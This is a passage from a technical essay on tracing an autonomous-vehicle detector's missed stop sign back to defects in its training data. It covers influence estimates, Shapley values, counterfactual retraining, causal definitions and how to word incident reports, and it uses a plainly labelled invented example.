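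Datamodels dispense with gradients. Engineers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's loss on the failing image, and fit a formula that predicts this loss from the list of included examples:

predicted loss = β₀ + Σ βᵢ · (1 if example i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

The coefficient βᵢ is the example's score. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) lists datamodels among the alternatives to Shapley values, which divide credit among examples while accounting for how they combine. The linear formula assumes that an example's effect doesn't depend on which others are present, but it assumes nothing about how training works. However, methods of this kind typically need tens of thousands of retrainings, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025). If one training run of a detector took a day, 10,000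 runs would take a single machine about 27 years.

### What changes for an object detector

Most of these methods grew up with classifiers, which give one answer per image. *Coreset Selection for Object Detection* (2024) objects that methods for selecting training data commonly assume one object per image, which is rarely true of real scenes. A detector's loss on an image has many parts:

ℓ(image) = Σ (class term + box term) over annotated objects + Σ over places without an object

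If engineers score the whole image, twenty parked cars may outweigh the one half-hidden stop sign. They can instead take the gradient of only the sign's loss terms. However, *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) notes that the standard derivation of influence functions needs a loss with a separate term for each training example. A detector's loss usually separates by image, but it doesn't separate cleanly by object. When someone deletes a sign's annotation, the sign's pixels become background, and the detector learns to ignore them. To remove the sign's influence altogether, engineers would have to exclude that part of the image from the loss, as KITTI's "don't care" regions do.

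Engineers also have to choose which part of the failing image's loss to explain. *Why Object Detectors Fail* (2022) distinguishes five mechanisms inside a detector that can produce a miss, which involve region proposal, box placement, confusion with another class, confusion with the background, and calibration of the classifier's scores. If the detector found the sign but placed the box badly, engineers should use the gradient of the box term, because the gradient of the class term could lead them to images unrelated to the mistake.

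A detector may output no box for a sign it misses. *Extending Dataset Pruning to Object Detection* (Yagi, 2025) matches each annotated object to the overlapping prediction of the same class with the highest IoU or, if there is none, to the best overlapping prediction of any class. If no prediction overlaps the object, the match is undefined. Engineers can instead annotate the missed sign, calculate the training loss as if the image were a training image, and take the gradient of that loss. This avoids the problem because training has to compare every annotated object with some of the network's internal candidates, even if they all have very low scores.

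Yagi's experiments show that a score that is useful for classification can stop being useful for detection. Yagi wanted to shrink a dataset while keeping its most informative images. After Yagi removed 90 percent of the images in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, at random, a detector trained on the rest reached a mean average precision of 28.1 percent. When Yagi instead used AUM, an established score from classification research, to choose which images to keep, the detector reached only 17.0 percent. This result is a good reason to test influence estimates on detectors before relying on them, although AUM is not itself an influence estimate.

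Video adds another problem, because a group of similar neighbouring frames can affect a model far more than the estimates for single frames suggest. Suppose 30 nearly identical frames show the same half-hidden sign, and a one-parameter model learns to recognise such signs only from them. With a standard penalty on large parameters, its score for the sign is 30/(30 + 1) = 0.968. Removing one frame lowers the score only to 29/30 = 0.967, so each frame seems unimportant, but removing all 30 lowers it to 0. The 30 single-frame influence estimates add up to a predicted drop of only 0.03. Engineers should therefore treat all the frames of a sign, or a whole recording drive, as one unit and confirm its effect by retraining without it.

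### Studies on detectors and driving data

Few studies have applied influence estimates to detectors or driving data. Thörnblom (2018), in *Predicting Impact of Training Data for Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested influence functions on a network that classified images by whether they contained a pedestrian, without locating the pedestrian. Using part of the KITTI dataset and a deliberately simple network, she compared the predicted effects of training images on one test image with the effects of retraining without them, and found no correlation. The result is early and comes from a single test image, but it shows that success on the small images in standard research datasets does not necessarily carry over to road scenes.

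*Influence Selection for Active Learning* (2021) applies the idea to real object detectors, but uses it to estimate which unlabelled images would help a detector most once labelled. Detectors trained on the images it chose did better than those trained on images chosen by competing methods. This suggests that the estimates are useful on average over many images, but it doesn't show whether the estimate for a particular image is right.

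In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published estimates of how much each of 208,413 synthetic driving scenes affected the performance of three end-to-end planners. To check the estimates for one planner, DiffusionDrive, they ranked the scenes by estimated effect, split them into five equal groups, and retrained the planner with one group removed at a time. DiffusionDrive scored 84.31 on a driving benchmark when trained on all the scenes. Removing each of the two lowest-ranked groups raised the score by 0.70 and 1.41 points, while removing the highest-ranked group lowered it by 1.30.

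The rank correlation between the groups' average scores and the effect of removing each group was −0.90, where −1 is perfect. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only five groups of about 42,000 scenes each. A method can rank such large groups well and still be wrong about most individual scenes. Xu and colleagues also calculated the scores only for the part of the network that produces the path, and held the earlier layers fixed. An example that mainly affected how the earlier layers process images could therefore get a misleading score.

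The scores differed greatly between the three planners, with rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. The top quarters of any two rankings overlapped by about 15 percent (the scenes they share divided by all the scenes in either), compared with about 14 percent for two quarters chosen at random. Xu and colleagues conclude that a scene's value depends on the model that learns from it. Noise in the scores could produce the same disagreement, and recalculating them for a second training run of the same planner would show how much of it is noise. Either way, engineers shouldn't use scores from one model to explain another model's failure.

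### Checking estimates against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which works as follows:

1. Remove a random 1 percent of the training data, retrain, and measure the loss on a chosen test image.
2. Predict that loss by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
3. Repeat this for many random removals.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A value of 1 means that they have the same order, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than guesses.

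For several years after 2017, the estimates often matched the results of retraining poorly. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* notes that they may still correlate with a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how an already trained network would change if its fit to one example were altered while its other outputs stayed nearly constant. That can help find wrong labels, but it does not show how the network would behave if trained without the example, which is what the investigator wants to know.

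MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in April 2025, does much better because it calculates the influence function exactly. It starts from the loss on the failing image and goes backward through the recorded training run. At each step, it calculates how the weight of every example in that batch affected that loss, then passes the remaining effect back to the step before. For small image classifiers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining without 1 percent of the data, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

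Explaining one test image with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK 20 to 100 times slower for a single image, but its running time hardly grows with more images, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each. MAGIC could therefore be faster for a single crash. *AdaDeDup* (2025) says that methods that calculate gradients with respect to the weights of individual examples typically require too much computation for detectors, but it addresses finding the best subset of a dataset, a much larger task than explaining one failure.

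MAGIC also requires a training process that the engineers can repeat exactly and that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. Many standard training routines don't respond smoothly, and detectors may be particularly prone to this problem because a tiny change can make the training program match an annotated sign to a different candidate box. One workaround is to begin the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but the scores then leave out anything the model learned in those steps.

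A fleet may produce hundreds of misses. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to explain 500 test images with fewer than 500 backward passes. On an image classifier with 10 million parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent removed. With 1 percent removed, their own method's correlation was 0.34 using 50 passes and 0.45 using 100. On a language model with 92 million parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.995 and their method's was 0.39 using 50 passes. So far, using 90 percent fewer passes has reduced the correlation by more than half.

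With this method, one backward pass can explain any weighted sum of losses, so engineers can analyze a group of similar failures together. If a detector missed 500 half-hidden signs, for example, they could find which training images contributed to the total loss in one pass. Explaining each sign individually would take a separate pass for each.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied errors in methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn. They found three kinds: a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure, approximations in the formula, and small effects of hardware and rounding. The most important mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The older formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter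 and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it and the older formulas with retraining.

| Model | Learning rate (step size) | Correlation, older formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
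| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The corrected formula did better in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. When the rate was high, even the corrected formula was almost useless for the image network. Its errors also accumulate, so the scores were less reliable for examples the model had processed early in training. Deng and colleagues give a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. In tests on two small image networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. An investigator could use them to decide which scores to ignore.

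The largest model in the study had about one billion parameters, and none of the models was a detector. The study also measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. Removing an image from the dataset is a bigger change, because a detector like SMIRK's trains on each image ten times.

A method whose predictions correlate highly with the actual effects of removing random sets of training images may still rank the wrong images highest for a rare failure. Those correlations are measured mostly on ordinary test images, and an investigator won't remove training images at random. Before engineers act on a ranking, they should remove the highest-scoring images, retrain with several random seeds, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of similar, low-scoring images.

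### Scores cannot point to missing images

All these methods rank only examples in the training data, so if the detector missed a sign because nobody had collected anything like it, the ranking won't include the cause.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) analyses a two-parameter model. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example except one. For a test input where only x₂ is nonzero, that one example receives all the credit for the prediction. Without that example, the model would wrongly predict zero for every such input, and each remaining example would have a score of exactly zero. Nobody could tell from the scores that x₂ never varied in the training data.

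In a real network, features overlap, so the scores are rarely all zero. The method always returns ten top-ranked examples. If the training data has no half-hidden signs, the list might contain clear stop signs, wet signs and red advertisements, and it may look as convincing as one that contains the real cause.

Shared features of the high-scoring images can still suggest a gap in the training data. *TRAK* found that these images tend to resemble the test image in meaning. If the most helpful images for a sign missed in daytime rain all show rain at night, engineers should check whether the dataset has any signs in daytime rain. As with distances in feature space, they can compare the missed sign with similar signs that the detector found. A gap is more likely if those signs have several strongly helpful training images and the missed sign has none.

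Bacha and George also map which regions of a training image mattered. In one example, a training photograph shows both a person and a dog. The person's region matters most for a test image of a person, and the dog's region for a test image of a dog. For a half-hidden stop sign, such a map might show that the detector had learned from the pole or the junction behind the sign rather than from its red octagon. Engineers should confirm this by masking the region and retraining, as Bacha and George did, because some maps of this kind look just as plausible for a network with scrambled parameters.

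If engineers already suspect a gap in the training set, they can also score images from outside it. The influence formula needs only an example's gradient, so they can use a few new photographs of half-hidden signs in rain to estimate whether adding them would help. Xu and colleagues use their scores this way to choose among candidate scenes. Engineers still have to think of the condition and find the photographs.

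### Influence is not fault

In the example of the ten stop signs, the two objects labelled y = 0 could have been red advertisements partly hidden behind a tree, rather than overlooked signs. The annotators would then have been right not to label them as signs. The inputs and labels would be unchanged, so every influence estimate would be too. Each advertisement would have contributed to the miss as much as an overlooked sign, even though its label would be correct.

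Negative scores often arise when the model treats a training example as similar to the test image but the two have different labels. Bacha and George explain that such an example can count against the correct answer. The example's label may be wrong, or the model may be unable to tell two different things apart. Only someone who looks at the image and the labelling guideline can decide which.

The right repair depends on whether the two objects are overlooked signs or advertisements. If they are signs, correcting their labels raises the score of half-hidden signs from 0.5 to 1 and does no harm. If they are advertisements, deleting them also raises the score to 1, and the failing sign now passes. But the model will then give half-hidden advertisements a score of 1 as well, and the vehicle may brake for them. A better remedy would be to help the model distinguish signs from advertisements,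 for example with higher-resolution images or more examples of both.

A wrong label can also have almost no influence on the failure. It still breaches a dataset requirement such as DR3, and the developer has to correct it, but the correction is unlikely to make the model detect the sign it missed.

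## Attributing one failure when several data defects are present

A dataset can have several defects that could each explain the same miss. Suppose that the stop-sign detector from Hawkins's example misses a partly hidden sign in heavy rain. Its engineers search the training data and find three suspects:

- **A:** There are too few images of heavy rain, which breaches DR5.
- **B:** The boxes on hidden signs are inconsistent. Some annotators marked the whole sign, as DR3 requires, and others marked only the visible part.
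- **C:** The training images come from a different camera, which resembles the vehicle's camera less closely than the check for DR1 assumed.

The engineers use counterfactual retraining, which means repairing a suspected defect in the training data and retraining the detector to see whether the error disappears. For every combination of repairs, they train many detectors with different random seeds and run each one on the image of the missed sign. The figures in this table are invented.

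| Defects repaired | Probability that a retrained detector misses the sign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – |
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A and C | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.50 |

### Which defect comes first

If the company can make only one repair, it should choose C, which lowers the miss probability twice as much as A or B alone. If it can make two, it should repair A and B. Starting with C and then adding the next best repair would leave the miss probability at 0.45, while repairing A and B would lower it to 0.20.

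The Shapley value gives a different ranking. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's gains among its members. Here, it averages each repair's contribution over all six orders in which the engineers could make the three repairs. Repair A contributes 0.05 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.35 when it follows only B, 0.05 when it follows only C, and 0.35 in the two orders where it comes last:

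(2 × 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.35) ÷ 6 = 0.20

B has the same value by the same calculation. C contributes 0.10 in every order, so its value is 0.10. The three values add up to 0.50, the reduction from making all the repairs.

Ranking the single repairs shows which defect to fix if the others remain, whereas the Shapley values divide the credit for the full improvement among the defects. They do not predict the effect of any one repair, and in this example repairing A never lowers the miss probability by exactly 0.20, its Shapley value. Repairing A and B together lowers the miss probability by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley values assign half of this extra reduction to each. This equal split follows from a rule for sharing credit, and no retraining experiment could show that it is the right one.

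Engineers may also want to know which defect would do the most harm if they repaired all the others. The harm would be 0.35 if only A or only B remained, and 0.10 if only C remained. This ranking matters if, for example, the company wants to keep using images from the old camera.

### Twelve misses or eleven

In practice, the engineers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of training runs. With 20 runs per combination, a probability of 0.60 corresponds to 12 misses and 0.55 to 11, so the whole apparent effect of repairing A could come from one run. The standard error of the difference is

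√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.16

which is about three times the difference itself. To bring the standard error down to 0.025, the engineers would need (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.025² = 780 runs per combination, or 6,240 for all eight. If each run took a day, this would keep one machine busy for 17 years. Even then, the difference would be only two standard errors, and about half of such experiments would fail to reach the usual 5 percent significance level.

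Larger effects can be detected with far fewer runs. After 20 runs per combination, repairing A and B together lowers the probability by 0.40, with a standard error of 0.14. A's lead over C in the Shapley ranking is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.11. The engineers could therefore report that repairing A and B together helps, but they could not reliably rank the three defects.

The number of training runs needed grows quickly. *LoRIF* (2026) measures the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a small language model's training data. For each of 50 random seeds, this took one run with all the data and 50 runs with one example missing, or 2,550 runs in total.

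Engineers often use the same seeds for the original and the repaired data, hoping that the random effects will cancel out. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses four matched seeds to compare detectors and warns that matched runs are not identical, because the images and the training path still differ. Four seeds are also too few for a firm conclusion. If a repair had no effect, all four results would still change in the same direction with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5 percent, compared with about 3 percent for six seeds.

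*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) tested how far two nearly identical training runs drift apart. The experiments copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with matched seeds, so that their random choices were the same. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge. Repairing thousands of labels is a much bigger change, so matched seeds probably cancel little of the noise when a detector trains from scratch. They may help more with the stop-sign detector, which started from an existing truck network. Pre-trained networks were far more stable in the paper's experiments, although their stability varied greatly between tasks.

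The noise can also make a good influence method look bad. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance due to training randomness with the variance due to training on different random subsets of the data. The ratio λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. If engineers average R runs per subset, the noise multiplies the measured correlation between predictions and results by

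1 ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

At a ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reduces the number of training runs needed to judge an attribution method, but an investigator can't use it to determine how one particular training run would have turned out with different data.

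### One miss and a raised miss rate

The table describes detectors that the engineers might train, but the vehicle's detector, which missed the sign, came from a single training run. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, which concerns particular events. Whether a shortage of rain images makes detectors miss more hidden signs is a question of type causality. It is much harder to establish actual causality, which here means that the shortage made this detector miss this sign.

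Suppose the engineers repair A, the shortage of rain images, and retrain once, and the new detector finds the sign. This would happen 45 percent of the time with the repair and 40 percent of the time without any repair. One success is therefore almost no evidence that the shortage caused the miss.

Even if the table were known exactly, it would not determine whether repairing A would have prevented this miss. Suppose 100 training runs are each repeated with the same seed after repairing A, and 60 of the detectors miss the sign without the repair and 55 miss it with the repair. The repair could have prevented five of the 60 misses and caused no new ones, or it could have prevented 45 and made all 40 of the previously successful detectors miss. The probability that repairing A would have prevented this miss could be anywhere from 8 percent (5 out of 60) to 75 percent (45 out of 60). For A and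 B together, the same reasoning gives a range of 67 to 100 percent, which is strong enough to be useful.

The engineers could narrow the range by repeating the deployed detector's training run with every recorded random choice unchanged and only the data repaired. Hardware and rounding can still alter the result, but Deng and colleagues found these effects small. A bigger problem is that the answer may depend on arbitrary details, such as where the new images fall in the training order. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the positions of two training images and kept the others in place. One of the two images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

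Miss rates are easier to study than individual misses. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the whole test set averaged 94.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. But only 36.2 percent of the networks classified one particular image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. The share that classified both correctly was 21.8 percent, close to the 22.0 percent expected if the two results were independent.

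If misses of stop signs were equally independent, testing one detector on 780 different hidden signs would measure the average miss rate at least as precisely as testing 780 detectors on one sign. However, Jordan found that this independence does not hold when the test images differ systematically from the training images. Defects A and C imply such a difference, so the engineers need several training runs as well as many signs.

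Detector results also vary with the random seed. In *Order Matters* (2026), the average precision of four detectors on everyday photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.15 points over three seeds. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), a detector trained on Cityscapes driving scenes varied by 0.82 points over five seeds. These scores are averages over all objects, and a more specialised property can vary much more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a proof can guarantee that small changes won't alter a network's answer. That share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percent over ten seeds, compared with 0.1 percent for accuracy in an earlier study of image classifiers. The variation in the miss rate on half-hidden signs in heavy rain could be closer to either extreme, so the engineers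 have to measure it.

Suppose the score on the test signs has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. With 20 runs per combination of defects, the standard error of the difference between two combinations would be about 1.3 points. A drop of 5 points would be clear, provided that the test signs come from many places. Twenty runs would not be enough to detect such a drop for a single sign.

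An average effect can also hide important differences between training runs. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same. A company that trains once would probably prefer the reliable 0.1-point gain, while one that trains 20 detectors and keeps the best has an 88 percent chance of getting the 1-point gain in at least one of them. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. For a detector whose average confidence is just above the threshold, that extra variation would cause more misses.

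### Joint causes, overdetermination and preemption

Courts and engineers commonly use the but-for test, under which defect A caused the miss if the detector would have found the sign without A. Engineers can apply this test by repairing one defect at a time. It works when the defects are joint causes, meaning that the miss occurs only when both are present, because repairing either one then prevents the miss.

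The but-for test fails under overdetermination, when either defect alone would have been enough to cause the failure. Halpern's example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. If either alone could have burned down the forest, removing only one would not have prevented the fire, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Similarly, an engineer who repairs defect A, sees no improvement, restores the original data and then repairs defect B could wrongly conclude that neither caused the failure.

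Halpern's modified definition, a revision of one that he and Judea Pearl published in 2001, deals with such cases. It describes the situation with variables and equations that determine each variable from the others. In the detector's case, the random seed can be part of the fixed background, so that the data determines the result. A set of facts is then an actual cause of the miss if it meets three conditions:

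1. The facts and the miss both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the miss, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of facts meets the first two conditions.

This table applies the definition to a detector trained on data with defects A and B.

| Structure | How the miss comes about | Effect of repairing only A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
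| Joint causes | The detector misses the sign only if both defects are present | It finds the sign | A is a cause, and so is B |
| Overdetermination | Either defect is enough for a miss | It still misses the sign | A and B together are a cause, and each is part of it |
| Preemption | Because of A, the detector proposes no region around the sign. If it had proposed one, B would have made it misplace the box | It still misses the sign, but for a different reason | A is a cause, and B is not |

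The clause about holding variables fixed is there to handle preemption. The detector never misplaced a box around this sign, because it never proposed a region there. If we hold fixed that it misplaced no box and repair A, the detector proposes a region and finds the sign, so A meets the second condition. Repairing B alone changes nothing, since the detector still proposes no region. The company has to repair both, even though B did not cause this failure, because B will cause the next miss once A is repaired.

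In the invented table, 60 of every 100 detectors miss the sign. If no repair ever makes a detector worse, between 30 and 35 of those 60 would find it only after the engineers repaired both A and B, so joint causes cannot account for most of the misses. This fits either overdetermination or preemption. The miss probabilities do not distinguish the two, but the detectors' unfiltered outputs might, because under preemption, repairing only A should replace missing boxes with misplaced ones.

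The verdicts depend partly on the definition. Under the 2001 version and a 2005 update, the lightning and the match are each a full cause of the fire, while under the modified version they are parts of a cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right. The verdicts also depend on which variables are in the model. Adding variables for how the fire started makes the lightning and the match full causes under the modified definition too.

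Later work has not removed this dependence. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a theory of causality, as a case where the theory recognises a cause that fails the but-for test. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes a rival definition based on sufficient conditions. Among Halpern and Pearl's own examples, it gives a different answer from the modified version of their definition in only one case, where Halpern accepts that the modified version is wrong. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses the modified version, and cites 2025 work that extends a rival approach to probabilistic models.

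An investigator can avoid most of these disputes by reporting what happened under each combination of repairs. For example, the report could state that repairing either defect alone rarely helped but repairing both usually did, which is informative whichever definition the reader prefers.

### Evidence that defects interact

Measurements on real datasets show that the effects of data defects are not always additive, although most of this evidence comes from outside driving. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned documents used to test document classifiers. About 10.5 percent had wrong labels, 35.2 percent of the test documents had a near-copy in the training set, and most pages carried identification codes that revealed the document type. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points. But when Larson and Leach corrected all the defects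 together and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the 11-point loss alone. Some of the gain probably comes from correcting the test labels, which makes the measurement more accurate but does not improve the model.

*When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025) reports interactions between defects in data used to predict which software modules contain bugs. Outliers, which people usually assume are harmful, were associated with better performance when combined with some other defects. The paper states that its statistical models describe associations and do not establish causes.

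An experiment on object detectors had a different result. In *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a standard detector on everyday photographs after randomly shifting the annotated boxes and giving some objects the wrong class. The table shows the detector's mean average precision in percent.

| Largest shift, as a share of box size | No wrong classes | 20% wrong classes | 40% wrong classes |
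|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.5 | 70.7 | 66.9 |
| 40% | 59.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 |

Raising the share of wrong classes from zero to 40 percent lowered the score by 8.6 points with the smaller shifts and 9.3 points with the larger ones. The combined damage from the two defects was close to the sum of their separate effects. Li and colleagues spread the errors at random over the whole dataset and averaged the results over 20 classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about a small group such as hidden signs in rain. But it is a good reason not to assume an interaction before measuring it.

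Whether the effects of repairs add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. In the invented table, repairing C always lowers the miss probability by 0.10. This prevents a sixth of the misses when C is the only repair, but half of the remaining misses when A and B have already been repaired. An investigator who reports percentage reductions would therefore find an interaction between C and the other repairs, while one who reports absolute differences would not.

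Influence scores have a related weakness for judging a whole defect, such as all the inconsistent boxes. Engineers usually add up the scores of the individual images, but the sum can miss most of a group's effect, as with the 30 similar video frames described earlier. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that these sums correlate well with the actual effects of removing groups but tend to underestimate them. The sums tend to overestimate the effect of adding a group.

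Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how pairs of examples act together. If δ is the estimated change in the model's parameters from removing the group, their estimate of the change in loss is

g · δ + ½ · δ · Hδ

where g is the slope of the loss on the failing image and H describes how that loss curves. The first part is the usual sum. The second part grows when many examples push the parameters in the same direction. In general, similar examples with the same label duplicate one another's effect, while similar examples with different labels reinforce each other.

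Heo and colleagues compared both estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples to make the test hard. The correlation between the usual sum and the retraining results ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding the extra term improved the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. None of the models was a detector, and the largest image model was a small classifier. For now, such estimates could help engineers decide which repairs to test together, but engineers would still need to run those tests.

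### Repairs that change more than one thing

Counterfactual retraining compares a repaired dataset with the original, but the two may differ in more than the defect. This problem is usually called confounding. Each of the three repairs causes its own unintended changes.

| Repair | What else may change | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Add heavy-rain images (A) | More images, more stop signs and more training steps | Add the same number of stop signs in dry weather |
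| Delete inconsistent boxes or their images (B) | Fewer stop signs, and a different balance between classes | Delete the same number of correctly labelled stop signs, or redraw the boxes instead |
| Replace images with ones from the vehicle's camera (C) | New streets, weather and annotators | Record the same streets with both cameras and label both sets under the same rules |

Adding images also increases the number of training steps, which is easy to overlook. With SMIRK's settings of eight images per batch and ten passes through the data, 5,000 more images add 6,250 steps. Engineers can keep the number of steps constant, but the detector then sees each original image less often, so neither choice removes the confounding completely. Training the detector both ways would show whether the choice affects the result.

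Deleting data can upset the balance between classes. If 300 of 1,200 stop-sign images had inconsistent boxes and the engineers deleted them, the detector would lose a quarter of its stop-sign examples. It might then miss more signs, and the engineers could wrongly conclude that the inconsistent boxes had been harmless. When Heo and colleagues used the usual influence scores to choose small training sets of handwritten digits, the chosen images came mostly from a few classes, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on images picked at random.

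In practice, the three repairs are also likely to be made together. If the company sends out its own vehicles to record heavy rain and has the new images labelled under a corrected guideline, those images supply rain, consistent boxes and the right camera. If the miss probability then falls from 0.60 to 0.10, engineers might credit the rain, although adding rain images alone would have lowered it only to 0.55. To separate the effects, they would need rain images from the old camera and a second set of labels that reproduces the old inconsistency. They would use the second set only for the experiment, never in a vehicle.

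The test set must also stay the same throughout, so the engineers should correct any wrong test labels before the first run.

### Whether a safety case needs a specific root cause

A reviewer could reasonably refuse to accept a new detector until the engineers have named the specific defect that caused the miss. The defects cast doubt on different parts of the safety case: A on every claim about heavy rain, B on claims about hidden objects, and C on claims about the whole dataset. The backward analysis that Burton recommends is partly meant to find improvements that would prevent a failure from recurring. A repair that works for an unknown reason may also stop working when the company changes its camera or moves to another city.

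However, the miss may have no single cause. If either A or B was enough to cause it, engineers who must name one root cause have to choose arbitrarily. If they chose the defect whose repair alone would help most, they would name C and leave in place the two defects that do the most harm together. Requiring a single cause could also delay a useful repair while the engineers ran thousands of training runs to separate small effects.

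Another reviewer might accept a list of contributing defects and a repair that has been shown to work. This suits a safety case, which concerns the detector that will be used from now on. The measured failure rate that Burton compares with the acceptance criterion does not depend on why the old detector failed. For very rare failures, however, a good test result is not enough, and Burton also asks for evidence about the causes of errors. He adds that causal analysis can be limited because a model's results are hard to explain, so he does not assume that engineers will always find the cause.

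Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the cause of a defect from the cause of the miss. When some annotators have marked only the visible part of a sign, there is usually a specific cause, such as an ambiguous guideline, and the lineage record may reveal it without any retraining. A safety case should require engineers to identify the cause of every defect that breaches a dataset requirement, because otherwise the same process will produce the defect again. The miss itself may not be attributable to one specific defect, so a list of contributing defects is enough, provided that the engineers test the repair on signs they did not use to develop it.

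However, if the company wants to leave a defect in place, it needs evidence about that specific defect. In the invented example, keeping the old camera's images after repairing A and B would leave the miss probability at 0.20 instead of 0.10. The company would have to show that the higher probability is acceptable, or that something else in the vehicle compensates for it.

### What an investigator can write

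The wording of an incident report should match the evidence behind it. The following table goes from weaker to stronger evidence, with invented results.

| Evidence | What the investigator may write | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An audit finds the defect | "The training data contained inconsistent boxes on hidden signs." | Whether the boxes had any effect on the miss |
| The defect is more common near missed signs than near similar signs that the detector found, or influence scores point to it | "The inconsistent boxes may have contributed to the miss." | Whether something else explains both the bad boxes and the miss |
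| One detector finds the sign after a repair | "One detector retrained on the repaired data found the sign." | Whether retraining on the old data would have done the same |
| Repeated runs with suitable comparisons, tested on many similar signs | "Repairing the boxes lowered the miss rate on such signs by 5 points (95 percent interval: 2.5 to 7.5)." | How the defect interacts with others, and what caused this miss |
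| The same, for every combination of repairs | "Repairing the boxes or adding rain images helped little, but doing both prevented most of the misses." | Whether this holds for the deployed detector |
| All of this, plus the deployed detector's logs and repeats of its own training run with only the data changed | "The inconsistent boxes and the shortage of rain images probably caused this miss." | Whether small changes in training would have changed the result |

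The last row says "probably" because the result of even an exact repeat of training can depend on details such as the order of the images. The second row needs "may have contributed" because nobody has yet changed the data to see what happens. An investigator should also avoid writing that a defect "did not contribute" just because repairing it alone made no difference, since under overdetermination the same would be true of every defect on the list.

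If the engineers had run only 20 detectors per combination on the one missed sign and obtained the frequencies in the invented table, they could report that repairing A and B together lowered the miss probability by 40 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 68. They could not say whether A, B or C mattered most. One detector in ten would still miss the sign after all three repairs, so the report should also list any causes outside the training data that they have not ruled out, such as rain that hides too much of the sign.

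## Repairing the data and revising the safety case

In the example of the half-hidden stop sign, adding heavy-rain images and making the boxes consistent prevented most of the misses. So far, the engineers have made these repairs only for an experiment. To get them into vehicles, they still have to:

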